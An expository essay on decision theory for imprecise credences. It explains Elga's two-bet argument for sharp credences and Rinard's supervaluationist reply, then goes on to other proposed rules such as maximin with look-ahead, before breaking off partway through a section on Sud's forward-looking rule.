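# Rinard's decision rule for imprecise credences and Elga's two-bet argument

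## Imprecise credences and Elga's two bets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of rational belief, represents a person's beliefs at a given moment by one probability function, which assigns a single number, called a sharp credence, to each proposition. Critics object that thin evidence often supports no particular number. They instead use a set of probability functions to represent the beliefs of someone with thin evidence, whose credences are then called imprecise.

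A theory of belief also has to fit with a theory of choice, which is difficult for imprecise credences. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga described two bets that together guarantee a profit, and argued that no acceptable decision rule stops a person with imprecise credences from refusing both. Susanna Rinard replied in 2015 with a rule on which it is indeterminate, for each bet, whether refusing it is permissible, but refusing both is determinately impermissible.

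### Evidence that supports no single number

Suppose a biased coin has landed heads on 83 per cent of several thousand tosses, in no discernible pattern. Anyone who knows this should be about 83 per cent confident that the next toss will land heads. Elga contrasts this with a stranger on the street who pulls three things from a bag: a regular-sized tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? The onlooker has no statistics on what such people carry, and no symmetry divides the possibilities into equally likely parts. Figures of 18, 54 and 91 per cent all look made up. A range, say from 10 to 80 per cent, may seem a better answer.

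A faster computer would not help the onlooker narrow the range, because the evidence does not support a narrower one. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguished having a definite credence that nobody can measure exactly from having no definite credence at all. Levi called the first kind of credence "imprecise" and the second "indeterminate", but later writers mostly use "imprecise" for the second. On this view, even superhuman reasoners should sometimes lack a definite credence, because a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when the evidence is thin.

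James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, argues that a thinker should keep every probability function that the evidence does not rule out. The spread among those functions then reflects how unspecific the evidence is. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book helped make "imprecise probability" the usual term, held that beliefs should be indeterminate where information is scarce, and considered such scarcity the most important source of imprecision.

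The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates Joyce's thought with two coins. One is fair and has landed heads on roughly half of a hundred tosses. The other has an unknown bias, and nobody has seen it tossed. A thinker with sharp credences will probably give heads 0.5 in both cases, which doesn't distinguish having plenty of balanced evidence from having none. A set of functions can represent the difference, because every function gives 0.5 for the fair coin, while for the other coin the functions range from 0 to 1. Defenders of sharp credences answer that the difference appears in how the two credences change with new evidence, since one more head hardly moves the first and moves the second a good deal. That is a fair answer for coins, where symmetry suggests starting at 0.5, but the bag has no such starting point.

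A credal set is the set of probability functions that represents a thinker's beliefs. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani explains that whatever holds on every function in the set holds of the thinker. If every function gives toothpaste a probability of at least 0.1, the onlooker is at least 10 per cent confident of toothpaste. If toothpaste is likelier than rain tomorrow on some functions but not on others, the question of which the onlooker finds likelier has no answer.

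Joyce thinks that thin evidence requires imprecise credences, while other philosophers hold only that it permits them. Elga attacks the weaker claim, so his argument would refute both if it worked. The opposing thesis is that perfect rationality requires sharp credences. This thesis allows two onlookers to reasonably hold different sharp credences about the bag, such as 0.3 and 0.6, because it does not imply that only one number is correct.

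### The two bets

On the standard account, a rational agent chooses an option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Elga assumes an agent who cares only about money and values each further dollar as much as the last, so dollars can stand in for utility. If such an agent is 20 per cent confident of rain and is offered a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it does not, the agent values the bet at 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80 and takes it.

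Let H be a proposition, for instance that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers the agent Bet A and, as soon as she accepts or refuses it, offers her Bet B.

| Course of action | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | −$10 | +$15 |
| Accept B only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

The agent knows the whole arrangement before the first offer. Between the offers, she neither gains nor loses evidence about H, and she does not change her mind about how to weigh it. Her utility is linear in dollars throughout, and she regards the truth of H as independent of whether she bets on it.

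Write p for the probability of H. The expected utilities are then:

A: −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p

B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Refusing a bet is worth 0. An agent with a sharp credence may therefore refuse A only if p is at least 3/5, and may refuse B only if p is at most 2/5. No number satisfies both conditions, so she never refuses both bets. She doesn't always have to accept both, however. She does best with A alone if p is below 2/5, with B alone if p is above 3/5, and with both if p is between those points. The two expressions add up to 5 for every p, so at least one of the bets is always worth $2.50 or more to her.

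The main premise of Elga's argument is that any perfectly rational agent who is offered the two bets in sequence, under the conditions just given, will accept at least one of them. This is because she can see in advance that accepting both will leave her better off than refusing both, whether or not H is true.

In his abstract, Elga calls the argument a variant of the diachronic Dutch Book, in which an agent accepts bets at different times that together guarantee a loss. The label can mislead, because an agent who refuses both A and B loses no money but passes up a sure $5. If she values money linearly, missing that $5 is as bad as losing $5. But a bookmaker can repeatedly take money from the victim of a Dutch Book, and can't take any from an agent whose only fault is to turn down bets.

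Elga's premise rests on a comparison between packages of bets, but the agent in his case never chooses between packages. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, describes two forms of the problem. In the one-shot form, she picks one of the four rows of the table, and refusing both bets is plainly a mistake, since on every probability function it is worth $5 less than accepting both. In the sequential form, she makes two choices with two options each, and once she has refused A, the sure $5 is no longer available. Elga applies the one-shot verdict to the sequential form in his premise. He admits he has no further arguments for readers who do not accept that step, and asks them only to picture vividly an agent who refuses both bets and to agree that she is not perfectly rational. Most people will probably agree, but this is an appeal to intuition,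 and a philosopher with strong independent reasons for imprecise credences could reject it.

### Why the permissive rule allows both refusals

In Elga's example, the agent's credal set contains a function for every credence in H from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of each bet depends on which of these functions we use to calculate it.

| Probability of H | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
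|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $12.50 | −$7.50 |
| 0.3 | $7.50 | −$2.50 |
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.7 | −$2.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.8 | −$5.00 | $10.00 |

The permissive rule allows any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the credal set. Levi calls such options E-admissible. When the bookmaker offers A, the agent may refuse, because refusal is the better choice on the functions that give H more than 0.6. When the bookmaker offers B, she may refuse again, because refusal is the better choice on the functions that give H less than 0.4, even though there is no single function on which both refusals are the better choice.

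Seamus Bradley notes that Peter Hammond had already used a very similar example against Levi's rule in 1988. Levi was not troubled by this sort of result. When he discussed two choices about balls drawn from an urn, he denied that a rational agent must optimise by the same function in both. Elga quotes this passage and takes Levi to be openly accepting the refusal of both bets. But the urn choices are a milder case than the two bets, because they belong to separate hypothetical situations. Levi says that an agent who faced both choices at once would have a different problem, with four options.

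According to Elga, rules proposed by Walley, I. J. Good and several others also allow an agent to refuse both bets. Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that he was wrong to include one of these rules, maximin, which selects the option whose lowest expected utility across the credal set is highest. An agent who follows maximin won't refuse both bets if she reasons ahead about her second choice.

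Elga's argument applies to any imprecise credence, not only to one that ranges as widely as 0.1 to 0.8. Suppose an agent's credence in H runs from a to b, and pick two numbers t and s with a < t < s < b. Let one bet lose 1 − s if H is true and win s if not. Its expected utility is s − p, where p is the probability of H. Let the other bet win 1 − t if H is true and lose t if not, so that its expected utility is p − t. Some functions in the set put p above s and others put it below t, so the permissive rule lets the agent refuse each bet, although together they pay s − t for certain. Elga's bets are the case where s is 3/5 and t is 2/5, with every payoff multiplied by $25. The amount the agent forgoes shrinks as the range narrows, however.

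### Rules that forbid refusing both

A defender of imprecise credences needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but lets the agent accept or refuse Bet B when it is offered alone. Elga also asks that the rule have some natural motivation. He argues against imprecise credences by eliminating candidate rules, so his argument succeeds only if his list omits no rule that meets these requirements.

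The midpoint rule tells the agent to bet as if her credence were the middle of its range. For a range from 0.1 to 0.8 the middle is 0.45, which makes Bet A worth $3.75 and Bet B worth $1.25, so she accepts both. The drawback is that the rule leaves her no freedom in pricing bets. A ticket that pays $100 if the stranger's next object is toothpaste is worth exactly $45 to her, and she must not pay more. Elga finds this self-defeating because it is hard to see how evidence too thin to fix a probability could fix a price. The objection works against anyone who adopted imprecise credences because the evidence seemed not to settle on a number, but it is weaker against someone who uses credal sets only to record how much evidence there is.

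The rule has a worse defect, which Elga credits Sarah Moss with finding. An agent who follows it may bet in ways that no sharp agent would. For example, someone with no idea which of three rival hypotheses is true might have a credence in each that runs from 0 to 1. The midpoint rule prices a $1 ticket on each hypothesis at 50 cents, so she would pay $1.50 for all three tickets. Exactly one will pay out, so she is certain to lose 50 cents.

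Elga considers three further proposals, all of which make the second choice depend on the first. One of them, NARROW, does this by changing the agent's beliefs. When she acts, she discards the credence functions on which that act was not permissible. If she refuses Bet A, only functions that give H between 0.6 and 0.8 remain. Bet B is worth at least $5 on all of them, so she accepts it. But suppose someone's credence in rain is so imprecise that she may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. Under NARROW, she becomes confident of rain if she wears the poncho and confident of dry weather if she wears the suede, even though she has learned only what she is wearing, which has no bearing on the weather. This objection seems decisive, and it should especially trouble defenders of imprecise credences, because they objected to sharp credences on the grounds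 that belief should not go beyond the evidence.

PLAN, which Tom Dougherty described without endorsing, does not change the agent's beliefs. When she refuses A, she forms a plan to accept B, and she carries it out unless something unforeseen happens. If B is the only bet on offer, she has no such plan and may accept or refuse B.

Elga's reply uses the example of Sally, who cares only about money, values it linearly, and has a highly imprecise credence that it will rain. In the first situation, Sally refuses Bet A and is then offered Bet B. In the second, she is offered only Bet B. In both situations, she wins $15 if she accepts B and it rains, loses $10 if she accepts B and it does not rain, and neither gains nor loses if she refuses. Her beliefs about the rain are also the same in both, and she knows exactly what follows from each choice. Her options are therefore alike in every respect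 that she cares about, and Elga infers that rationality cannot require different things of her in the two situations. But PLAN forbids her to refuse B in the first situation and permits her to refuse it in the second, so PLAN is false.

One might object that the situations differ because refusing B would break a plan only in the first. Elga answers with a dilemma. If Sally dislikes breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, which the example rules out. If she does not mind, a bare rule against breaking plans has no more authority over her than a rule against breaking mirrors. Some philosophers, the resolute choice theorists, do believe in such a rule. David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and others hold that a rational agent sometimes has to follow her plan even when doing so does not particularly serve her desires at the time, and they point out that people who keep their plans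 can do better by their own standards. Elga cites an objection to them by Michael Bratman but does not claim to settle the dispute, so the case against PLAN depends on how it is resolved.

SEQUENCE, the last proposal, assesses series of acts as well as single acts. Refusing A is permissible, refusing B is permissible, and doing the one and then the other is not. This appears to respect Sally's case, since the act of refusing B has the same status in both situations. Elga argues that it does not. If perfect rationality means avoiding irrational sequences as well as irrational acts, then Sally can refuse B and remain perfectly rational in the second situation, but in the first her refusal would complete a forbidden sequence. Rationality would again be asking different things of her when nothing she cares about differs. (The published paper has "first" and "second" the wrong way round in this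 passage on page 10, which Elga's errata correct. The same slip at the top of page 9, in the argument against PLAN, went unnoticed.)

This last argument is less convincing than the one against PLAN. A defender of SEQUENCE can say that Sally's history differs between the two situations, and that this may affect whether her actions as a whole are rational even if it doesn't affect whether her present act is. But such a verdict gives her little guidance, because when the second offer arrives, the theory permits her to refuse it and also implies that she will have behaved irrationally if she does.

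The principle behind Sally's case applies beyond these proposals. Suppose an agent may refuse A, may refuse B when it is offered alone, and refusing A cannot make it impermissible for her to refuse B. Then she may refuse both bets, which contradicts the main premise. Elga concludes that no perfectly rational agent has the kind of credences that would make each refusal permissible. His reasoning relies on the assumption that each refusal is either permissible or not, which Rinard rejects.

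## Rinard's rule applied to the two bets

Some patches of paint lie between red and orange. A competent speaker who sees one in good light may hesitate to call it red, and no further fact about the patch would settle whether it is. Many exact lines between red and orange fit the way people use the two words. In supervaluationism, a theory of vague words, each of these lines is called a sharpening. (A line that made a ripe tomato orange would not be one.) A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. So "this patch is red" is indeterminate, but "this patch is either red or orange" is determinately true, because the patch falls on one side of the line on every sharpening. An either-or statement can therefore be determinately true when neither half of it is.

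*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) compares the functions in a credal set to the sharpenings of a vague word. *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities* (Rinard 2015) turns this comparison into a rule for choice. An act is permissible on a function if no alternative has a higher expected utility by that function. The act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on some functions but not others, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Rinard thinks earlier writers missed this option because they all assumed that a decision theory must classify every act as permissible or impermissible.

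### The verdicts

Elga's agent has a credence function for every credence in H from 0.1 to 0.8. Her best course of action changes where the credence in H is 2/5 and where it is 3/5.

| Probability of H | Best course | Refusing A | Refusing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Accept A only | Mistake | Permissible |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Accept both | Mistake | Mistake |
| Above 0.6 | Accept B only | Permissible | Mistake |

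(At exactly 0.4 she may also refuse B, and at exactly 0.6 she may also refuse A, because the options tie.)

Refusing A is permissible in one row and a mistake in the others, so it is indeterminate whether she may refuse A. The same goes for B. But in every row at least one refusal is a mistake, so if she refuses both bets, she has determinately made a mistake. It is indeterminate which refusal was a mistake and whether she made one mistake or two. Bradley attributes the same verdicts to Rinard.

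The permissive rule combines the permission in the bottom row with the one in the top row, whereas Rinard's rule assesses the pair of refusals one row at a time. Someone who follows Rinard can agree with Elga that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one bet, and that if each refusal is permissible, refusing both is too. Both claims are true on every function. She disagrees with Elga in rejecting the claim that an agent with imprecise credences is permitted to make each refusal.

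A less comfortable result of the rule is that none of her four courses of action is determinately permissible. Even accepting both bets, which guarantees her $5, is best only in the middle row, so it is indeterminate whether doing so is permissible.

A narrower range can remove part of the indeterminacy. If her credence in H runs from 0.45 to 0.8, Bet B is worth at least $1.25 on every function, so she determinately has to accept it and would be mistaken to refuse both bets. Bet A is worth anything from $3.75 to −$5, so it remains indeterminate whether she may refuse it.

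### Whether the agent has a sharp credence after all

On every function, the agent has exactly one credence in H, and therefore a sharp one. Supervaluationism thus seems to make it determinately true that she has a sharp credence, in which case Elga's conclusion would follow.

Some supervaluationists accept the wording. Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, a reply to Elga, allows that some number is the agent's credence, though it may be indeterminate which. Mahtani, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, develops a similar view by comparing credences with resting heart rates. A person's heart beats at slightly different rates depending on how she rests, so no exact figure is determinately her resting heart rate, but her resting heart rate is determinately above 20 beats a minute. If "credence" is vague in the same way, the orthodox claim that every rational agent has a precise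 credence is true. Mahtani offers this as an alternative to imprecise credences, whose defenders deny the orthodox claim.

Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, sides with those defenders and says they want to deny that the agent has a precise credence. Rinard proposes that if all the functions in the set agree that there is some number of a certain kind, but there is no number on which they all agree, the claim that there is such a number does not carry over to the agent.

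Whoever is right about the wording, the rule gives different verdicts for imprecise and sharp credences. An agent whose credence in H is exactly 0.6 is indifferent to Bet A. If the bookmaker raises its prize from $15 to $16, the bet's expected value to her becomes 40 cents and she has to accept it. For an agent whose credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the higher prize only moves the break-even credence from 0.6 to about 0.615. That is still well inside her range, so it remains indeterminate whether she may refuse.

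The rule agrees with the theory of sharp credences in one respect: a combination of choices is determinately impermissible if no function in the set makes it best. This rules out refusing both of Elga's bets, but Bradley argues that it also rules out some reasonable choices.

### Sally's two situations

Elga's argument about Sally worked against PLAN, and to a lesser extent against SEQUENCE, because both make her decision about Bet B depend on whether she has already refused Bet A. Roberts shows that a supervaluationist can avoid this. On the function that gives H a probability of 0.2, Bet B is worth 25 × 0.2 − 10 = −$5, so Sally should refuse it whether she has turned down Bet A or was never offered it. What she did earlier doesn't affect B's value on any other function either, so Roberts concludes that rationality determinately requires the same thing of her in both situations, although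 it is indeterminate what that is.

(Roberts swaps the names of Elga's bets, so that Bet A is the one that wins if H is true. The numbers here follow Elga. There is also a slip in the handout: one sentence has it that Sally is forbidden to "turn down" Bet B on some functions, where the reasoning needs "take".)

The two situations still differ. If Sally has already refused A, refusing B as well will make it determinately true that she has acted irrationally, which was not determinately true before. Roberts denies that she therefore has to accept B, because she may already have made her mistake. On the function that gives H a probability of 0.2, she made a mistake when she refused A, which was worth $10, and she would make another by accepting B. On the function that gives H a probability of 0.7, she was right to refuse A and should now accept B, which is worth $7.50.

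Elga stipulated that Sally cares only about money, so she doesn't care whether she has been irrational. He used this stipulation against PLAN, but here it helps Roberts. It answers a possible objection that accepting B leaves it open whether Sally has been irrational, and that this gives her a reason to accept B which she lacks when B is the only bet on offer.

Roberts's reply seems to succeed as a defence of consistency, but it leaves Sally without advice. She is not determinately required to accept either bet when it is offered. She could refuse both, and her choices would count as wrong under the theory only after the second refusal.

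### What the agent should do

The agent has to accept or refuse Bet A, even if it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, asks when such an option is worth choosing and begins with two principles.

Bales finds the first, CONSERVATIVE, "seemingly implicit" in Rinard's paper. Under CONSERVATIVE, determinately permissible options are choiceworthy, determinately impermissible ones are not, and there is no fact of the matter about whether the rest are. An agent deciding whether to refuse Bet A therefore gets no answer from it.

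The second, LIBERAL, comes from Williams (2014), *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. If some options are determinately permissible, only those are choiceworthy. If none is, every option that is permissible on at least one sharpening is choiceworthy. Williams argues that nobody has neutral grounds for criticising such a choice. A critic who calls it irrational to refuse A must rely on functions that give H a probability below 0.6, and is no more entitled to rely on those than the agent is to rely on the others. LIBERAL does give advice, but if the agent applies it to one bet at a time, it allows her to refuse A and then refuse B, just as the permissive rule does.

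Bales rejects both principles because of a case with three options and two sharpenings. On the first sharpening, O1 is better than O2, which is better than O3. On the second, O2 and O3 are equally good and both are better than O1. O3 is never better than O2 and is sometimes worse, so there seems to be no reason to choose it. But O3 ties for best on the second sharpening, so LIBERAL makes it choiceworthy, and CONSERVATIVE implies that there is no fact of the matter about whether it is choiceworthy.

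Bales gives a concrete version of the case, adapted from an example by Williams. Alice is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be Alice. She can arrange for that person to receive $20,000, to receive $1, or to watch her brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice wants money for herself and does not care whether strangers get any. She values Bob's gain as her own if she has to watch it, and otherwise would rather he stayed poor. If the person who comes out is Alice, the payment to Bob is best, the $20,000 is second and the $1 is last. If it is somebody else, the $20,000 and the $1 are equally good, and the payment to Bob is worst. It would be absurd for Alice to choose the $1.

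Bales's repair, MODEST, keeps the first two clauses of CONSERVATIVE and changes the third, so that an option whose permissibility is indeterminate is choiceworthy unless some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. This rules out the $1. Bales admits that a defender of CONSERVATIVE could insist that there is no fact about whether the $1 is choiceworthy and that people merely find it less appealing. Having to say this seems a serious drawback of keeping the principle.

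However, MODEST does not help with Elga's bets. Accepting A is better than refusing it on some functions and worse on others, so both options are choiceworthy, and the same is true of B. MODEST would forbid the agent to refuse both bets if she chose among the four courses of action at once, but in Elga's case she decides on each bet separately.

Rinard's rule can also forbid a compromise. Suppose a credal set contains only two functions, which give H probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7. On the first, A alone has an expected value of $10 and B alone −$5. On the second, A alone has an expected value of −$2.50 and B alone $7.50. Accepting both bets guarantees $5, but this is not the best option on either function, so Rinard's rule makes it determinately impermissible. Karge (2021), in *A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making*, avoids this by restating the rule so that an act is determinately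 impermissible only if some single alternative is better on every function.

Bales does not decide whether an agent may compromise in cases of this form. For those who think she may, Bales suggests adding up each option's value across the sharpenings and choosing the option with the highest total. The totals here are $7.50 for A alone, $2.50 for B alone and $10 for both, so the agent accepts both. But each total is twice what the option would be worth to someone with a sharp credence of 0.45. The proposal therefore makes an agent with a credal set bet as if she had a sharp credence, which was Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule.

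Williams does have an answer for choices made in sequence. The agent keeps a "scoreboard" of the sharpenings that her acts have not yet ruled out. Each act removes the sharpenings on which it was impermissible, and her next act must be permissible on at least one that remains. She chooses at random among the permissible options, and each option's chance equals the share of remaining sharpenings on which it is best. Williams designed this for questions like whether Alice survives the machine, but it can be tried on Elga's bets. If the sharpenings are credence functions spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent refuses A with a chance of 2/7. Only functions above 0.6 then remain, so she accepts B. If she accepts A, the functions up to 0.6 remain, and she refuses B with a chance of 3/5. She therefore never refuses both bets, whereas with two independent random choices she would refuse both with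 a chance of 6/49.

Elga put a further puzzle to Williams. Someone about to enter the machine can invest money now for the benefit of whoever comes out. If he survives, investing is worth 100 to him and declining is worth 10. If he does not, investing is worth −100 and declining is worth −90. He can also take a small bonus, worth 1, to decide in five minutes. He loses nothing by waiting, so he should surely take the bonus. But if he expects to choose at random later, with equal chances, delay is worth 56 on the sharpening where he survives and −94 on the one where he does not. Investing now is better than delay on the first sharpening, and declining now is better on the second.

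The most ambitious solution Williams considers is "mind-making", in which the agent assumes that he will act rationally. On the sharpening where he survives, he therefore expects to invest later, and on the other he expects to decline. Delay is then worth 101 or −89, and is the best option on each sharpening. When he acts, he really makes up his mind about whether he survives, because he takes his act as evidence of what was rational.

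This is more plausible for the machine than for the weather. If no fact settles whether Alice survives, an arbitrary judgement about it cannot be shown to be wrong. But tomorrow's weather will settle H, and an agent learns nothing about it by refusing Bet A, so for her mind-making amounts to Elga's NARROW. Williams also allows a more cautious reading, on which the scoreboard only keeps her actions consistent, without changing her beliefs. On that reading, she has to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A, even though she could have refused B if it were offered alone, so Elga's argument about Sally applies as it did to PLAN.

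### Exact ranges and inexact beliefs

Rinard has since raised a different problem, which is that the exact limits of a credal set seem as arbitrary as a sharp credence. A range looked like an improvement because no single number seems right for, say, someone's confidence that she will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. But there seems to be no better reason to set the range's upper limit at 0.0001 than at 0.00009 or 0.000121.

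The same difficulty, known as higher-order vagueness, arises for colours. Supervaluationism replaces the sharp line between red and orange with a sharp line between patches that are determinately red and patches that are not, but there seems to be no such line. In Elga's case, where the line falls affects what the agent must do. If her credence in H has an upper limit of 0.59, Bet A is worth at least 25 cents on every credence function in her set, and she determinately has to accept it. If the limit is 0.61, it is indeterminate whether she may refuse.

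Adding more categories does not remove the problem. Some philosophers say there are borderline cases of being borderline, and so on without end, but a sharp line then separates the patches that are not borderline at any level from the rest. Others give statements degrees of truth from 0 to 1, but a sharp line then separates statements true to degree 1 from all others. Rinard argues that the only way to avoid such lines is to deny that, in every case, a vague statement either is as true as possible or is not. This would require a non-classical logic, such as one without the law of excluded middle (the law that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true). Rinard does not work one out. Mahtani is more optimistic and holds that a supervaluationist about the word "credence" can accommodate higher-order vagueness, though a defender of credal sets cannot do so in the same way.

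In the meantime, Rinard proposes using sets and ranges as partial descriptions. The ranges from 0 to 0.7 and from 0 to 0.5 can both be accurate for the clover, and there need not be a narrowest accurate range. The verdict against refusing both of Elga's bets still holds, because refusing both is worth $5 less than accepting both at every probability from 0 to 1. The verdicts on the single bets are less secure. If a set is only a partial description, disagreement among its functions about Bet A no longer shows that it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse it, because a narrower accurate description might settle the question.

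## Other replies tested on the same two bets

Rinard's rule implies that refusing both bets is irrational, but it doesn't settle how the agent should respond when the bookmaker offers her Bet A. Other philosophers have looked for a rule that does, mostly by having her consider Bet B before she answers. A few deny that refusing both bets is irrational.

### Looking ahead with maximin

Maximin judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the credal set. If the agent's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and she considers each bet in isolation, she refuses both, because the lowest expected value is −$5 for A (at credence 0.8 in H) and −$7.50 for B (at credence 0.1).

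But she knows from the start that she will be offered B, so she can work out how she will respond to it if she accepts A and if she rejects A. For each case, the table gives the lowest expected utility of the position she would end up in.

| Answer to A | If she then accepts B | If she then refuses B | What maximin requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $5 | −$5 | Accept B |
| Refuse | −$7.50 | $0 | Refuse B |

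Her answer to A therefore determines whether she ends up with both bets or neither. The two bets together guarantee her $5, so she accepts A and then B. Teddy Seidenfeld made closely related points to Elga in a long email correspondence, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich reached the result independently. Elga credited all three when he conceded that his argument does not refute maximin. Chandler proved a general version in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

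The reasoning works because A and B have their lowest values on different functions. Those values add up to −$12.50, but the two bets together are worth $5 on every function. This also explains why maximin can require the agent to accept B once she holds A but to refuse it when it is the only bet on offer. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, finds nothing inconsistent in this, since accepting B guarantees a profit if she holds A and is risky if B is the only bet on offer. Maximin requires Sally to refuse B in both of the situations that Elga compared, one where she has refused A and one where she was never offered it.

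Maximin also doesn't make her bet like someone with a sharp credence. She would pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and at most $20 for one that pays $100 if H is false. A sharp agent's two prices would add up to $100. But her prices are still exact, which was Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule.

### Paying to avoid information

Elga made his concession with the reservation that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) gives an example with two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Somebody tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent may bet on black, gaining 3 units of utility if the marble is black and losing 1 if it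 is white.

Every function in her set gives black a probability of 0.5, because a shortage of black marbles in one urn means a surplus in the other. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so she wants it. Suppose she can first find out which urn the coin picked. If she learns that it was X, her credence in black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, since X may contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles. The same happens if she learns that it was Y. Statisticians call this dilation. The bet is now worth −1 at worst, so under maximin she declines it and gets 0. She can foresee this, so she will pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

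I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with sharp credences never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides, because she can adapt her choice to whatever she learns. Bradley and Steele think any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence. The agent with the urns can't count on doing so, because she expects to follow maximin later with her wider credences. Looking ahead won her $5 from Elga's bookmaker, but here it leads her to pay to avoid seeing the evidence.

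This is a serious drawback, but Mahtani points out that one has to weigh it against the drawback of Elga's alternative, on which every rational credence is sharp. Elga would also need a new objection to each further rule that someone combines with look-ahead reasoning.

### Chandler's weaker principle

Chandler notices that look-ahead reasoning requires more than the conditions in Elga's premise. The agent must also know her own credal set and be certain that it will not change with respect to H. She must be certain that she will choose rationally when the second offer arrives. She must also remember her answer to the first offer, and be certain beforehand that she will remember it. Chandler adds these conditions to Elga's premise to get a weaker principle, and argues that Elga has given no reason to insist on the stronger one.

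Maximin satisfies the weaker principle whatever the agent's range of credences. If her lowest credence in H is above 2/5, B has positive expected value even in the worst case, so she will accept it if she has refused A. If her lowest credence is 2/5 or less, refusing A has a worst-case expected value of at most $0, whatever she does about B. Accepting A has a worst-case expected value of at least $5, because she can then accept B too. She therefore accepts A.

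Maximax, which selects the option with the highest best case, also satisfies the principle, though Chandler leaves this question open. If the agent's highest credence is above 2/5, B is profitable on the most favourable function, so she accepts it after refusing A. If her highest credence is 2/5 or less, refusing A is worth at most $0, while accepting it is worth at least $5, so she accepts A.

The permissive rule violates even the weaker principle, though this takes more showing than Elga supposed. Elga calculated the value of A as if it were the only bet, whereas its value to someone who knows that B is coming depends on what she expects to do about B. Chandler redoes the calculation for a credal set with just two functions, one certain that H is true and the other certain that it is false. Whatever the agent does about A, accepting B is then better on one function and refusing it is better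 on the other. The rule allows either choice, so she cannot use it to predict which she will make. Suppose she thinks them equally likely. On the function that is certain of H, her options at the first offer are worth:

Accept A: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −$2.50

Refuse A: 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = $7.50

Refusing A is better on this function, so the rule permits it. When the bookmaker offers B, she may refuse again, because refusal is better on the other function. (Chandler's preprint names the wrong function at the last step. On the one it uses, which is certain that H is false, accepting A is worth $10 and refusing it −$5.)

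The result also holds for any rule that allows everything the permissive rule allows, such as maximality, which forbids an option only if some single alternative is better on every credence function.

### Judging choices in retrospect

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. Under one assumption, which they call Retrospective Rationality, a series of choices is irrational if the agent could have made another series that was certain to turn out better. They object that this principle is no help to someone deciding what to do. By the time the agent considers Bet B, she has already accepted or rejected Bet A, and can only make the best decision still open to her.

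This seems right for an agent who did not know that a second bet was coming. She could refuse A and then B without doing anything foolish, although she would miss $5. But Elga's bookmaker explains both bets beforehand, so his agent can foresee the missed $5, and criticising her does not require hindsight. It is still hard to say which choice she should have made differently. Once she has refused A, refusing B is not certain to turn out worse than accepting it, so a critic has to find fault with her refusal of A.

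Bradley and Steele also reject Elga's view that Sally's answer to A should make no difference to her decision about B. The bets are on the same proposition, so someone who has accepted A can use B as insurance. That matters to an agent who follows maximin or dislikes risk, but it is of little use to Sally, who values money linearly. On a function that gives H a probability of p, accepting B adds 25p − 10 dollars to her expected winnings whether or not she holds A. And Elga's argument is about what she should do after refusing A, when she has nothing to insure.

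In their later paper on evidence, Bradley and Steele distinguish between permitting an agent to pay to avoid free evidence and obliging her to. They favour rules that only permit it, and prove that one very permissive rule never obliges her to pay. One could defend that rule against Elga similarly, because it allows the agent to refuse both bets but never requires her to. Maximin without look-ahead reasoning requires her to refuse both, which is surely worse. But nobody who accepts Elga's premise can be content with a rule that even allows this.

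### Sud's forward-looking rule

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, accepts both Elga's premise and his verdict about Sally, and still finds a rule that satisfies them. Sally's case shows at most that an agent's past choices should not affect her present one, so she can still consider her future choices.

Sud calls a series of present and future choices admissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the credal set. An act is permissible only if it begins an admissible series. It also must not leave the agent at risk of completing an inadmissible series if another act would have removed that risk, whatever permissible choices she made later.

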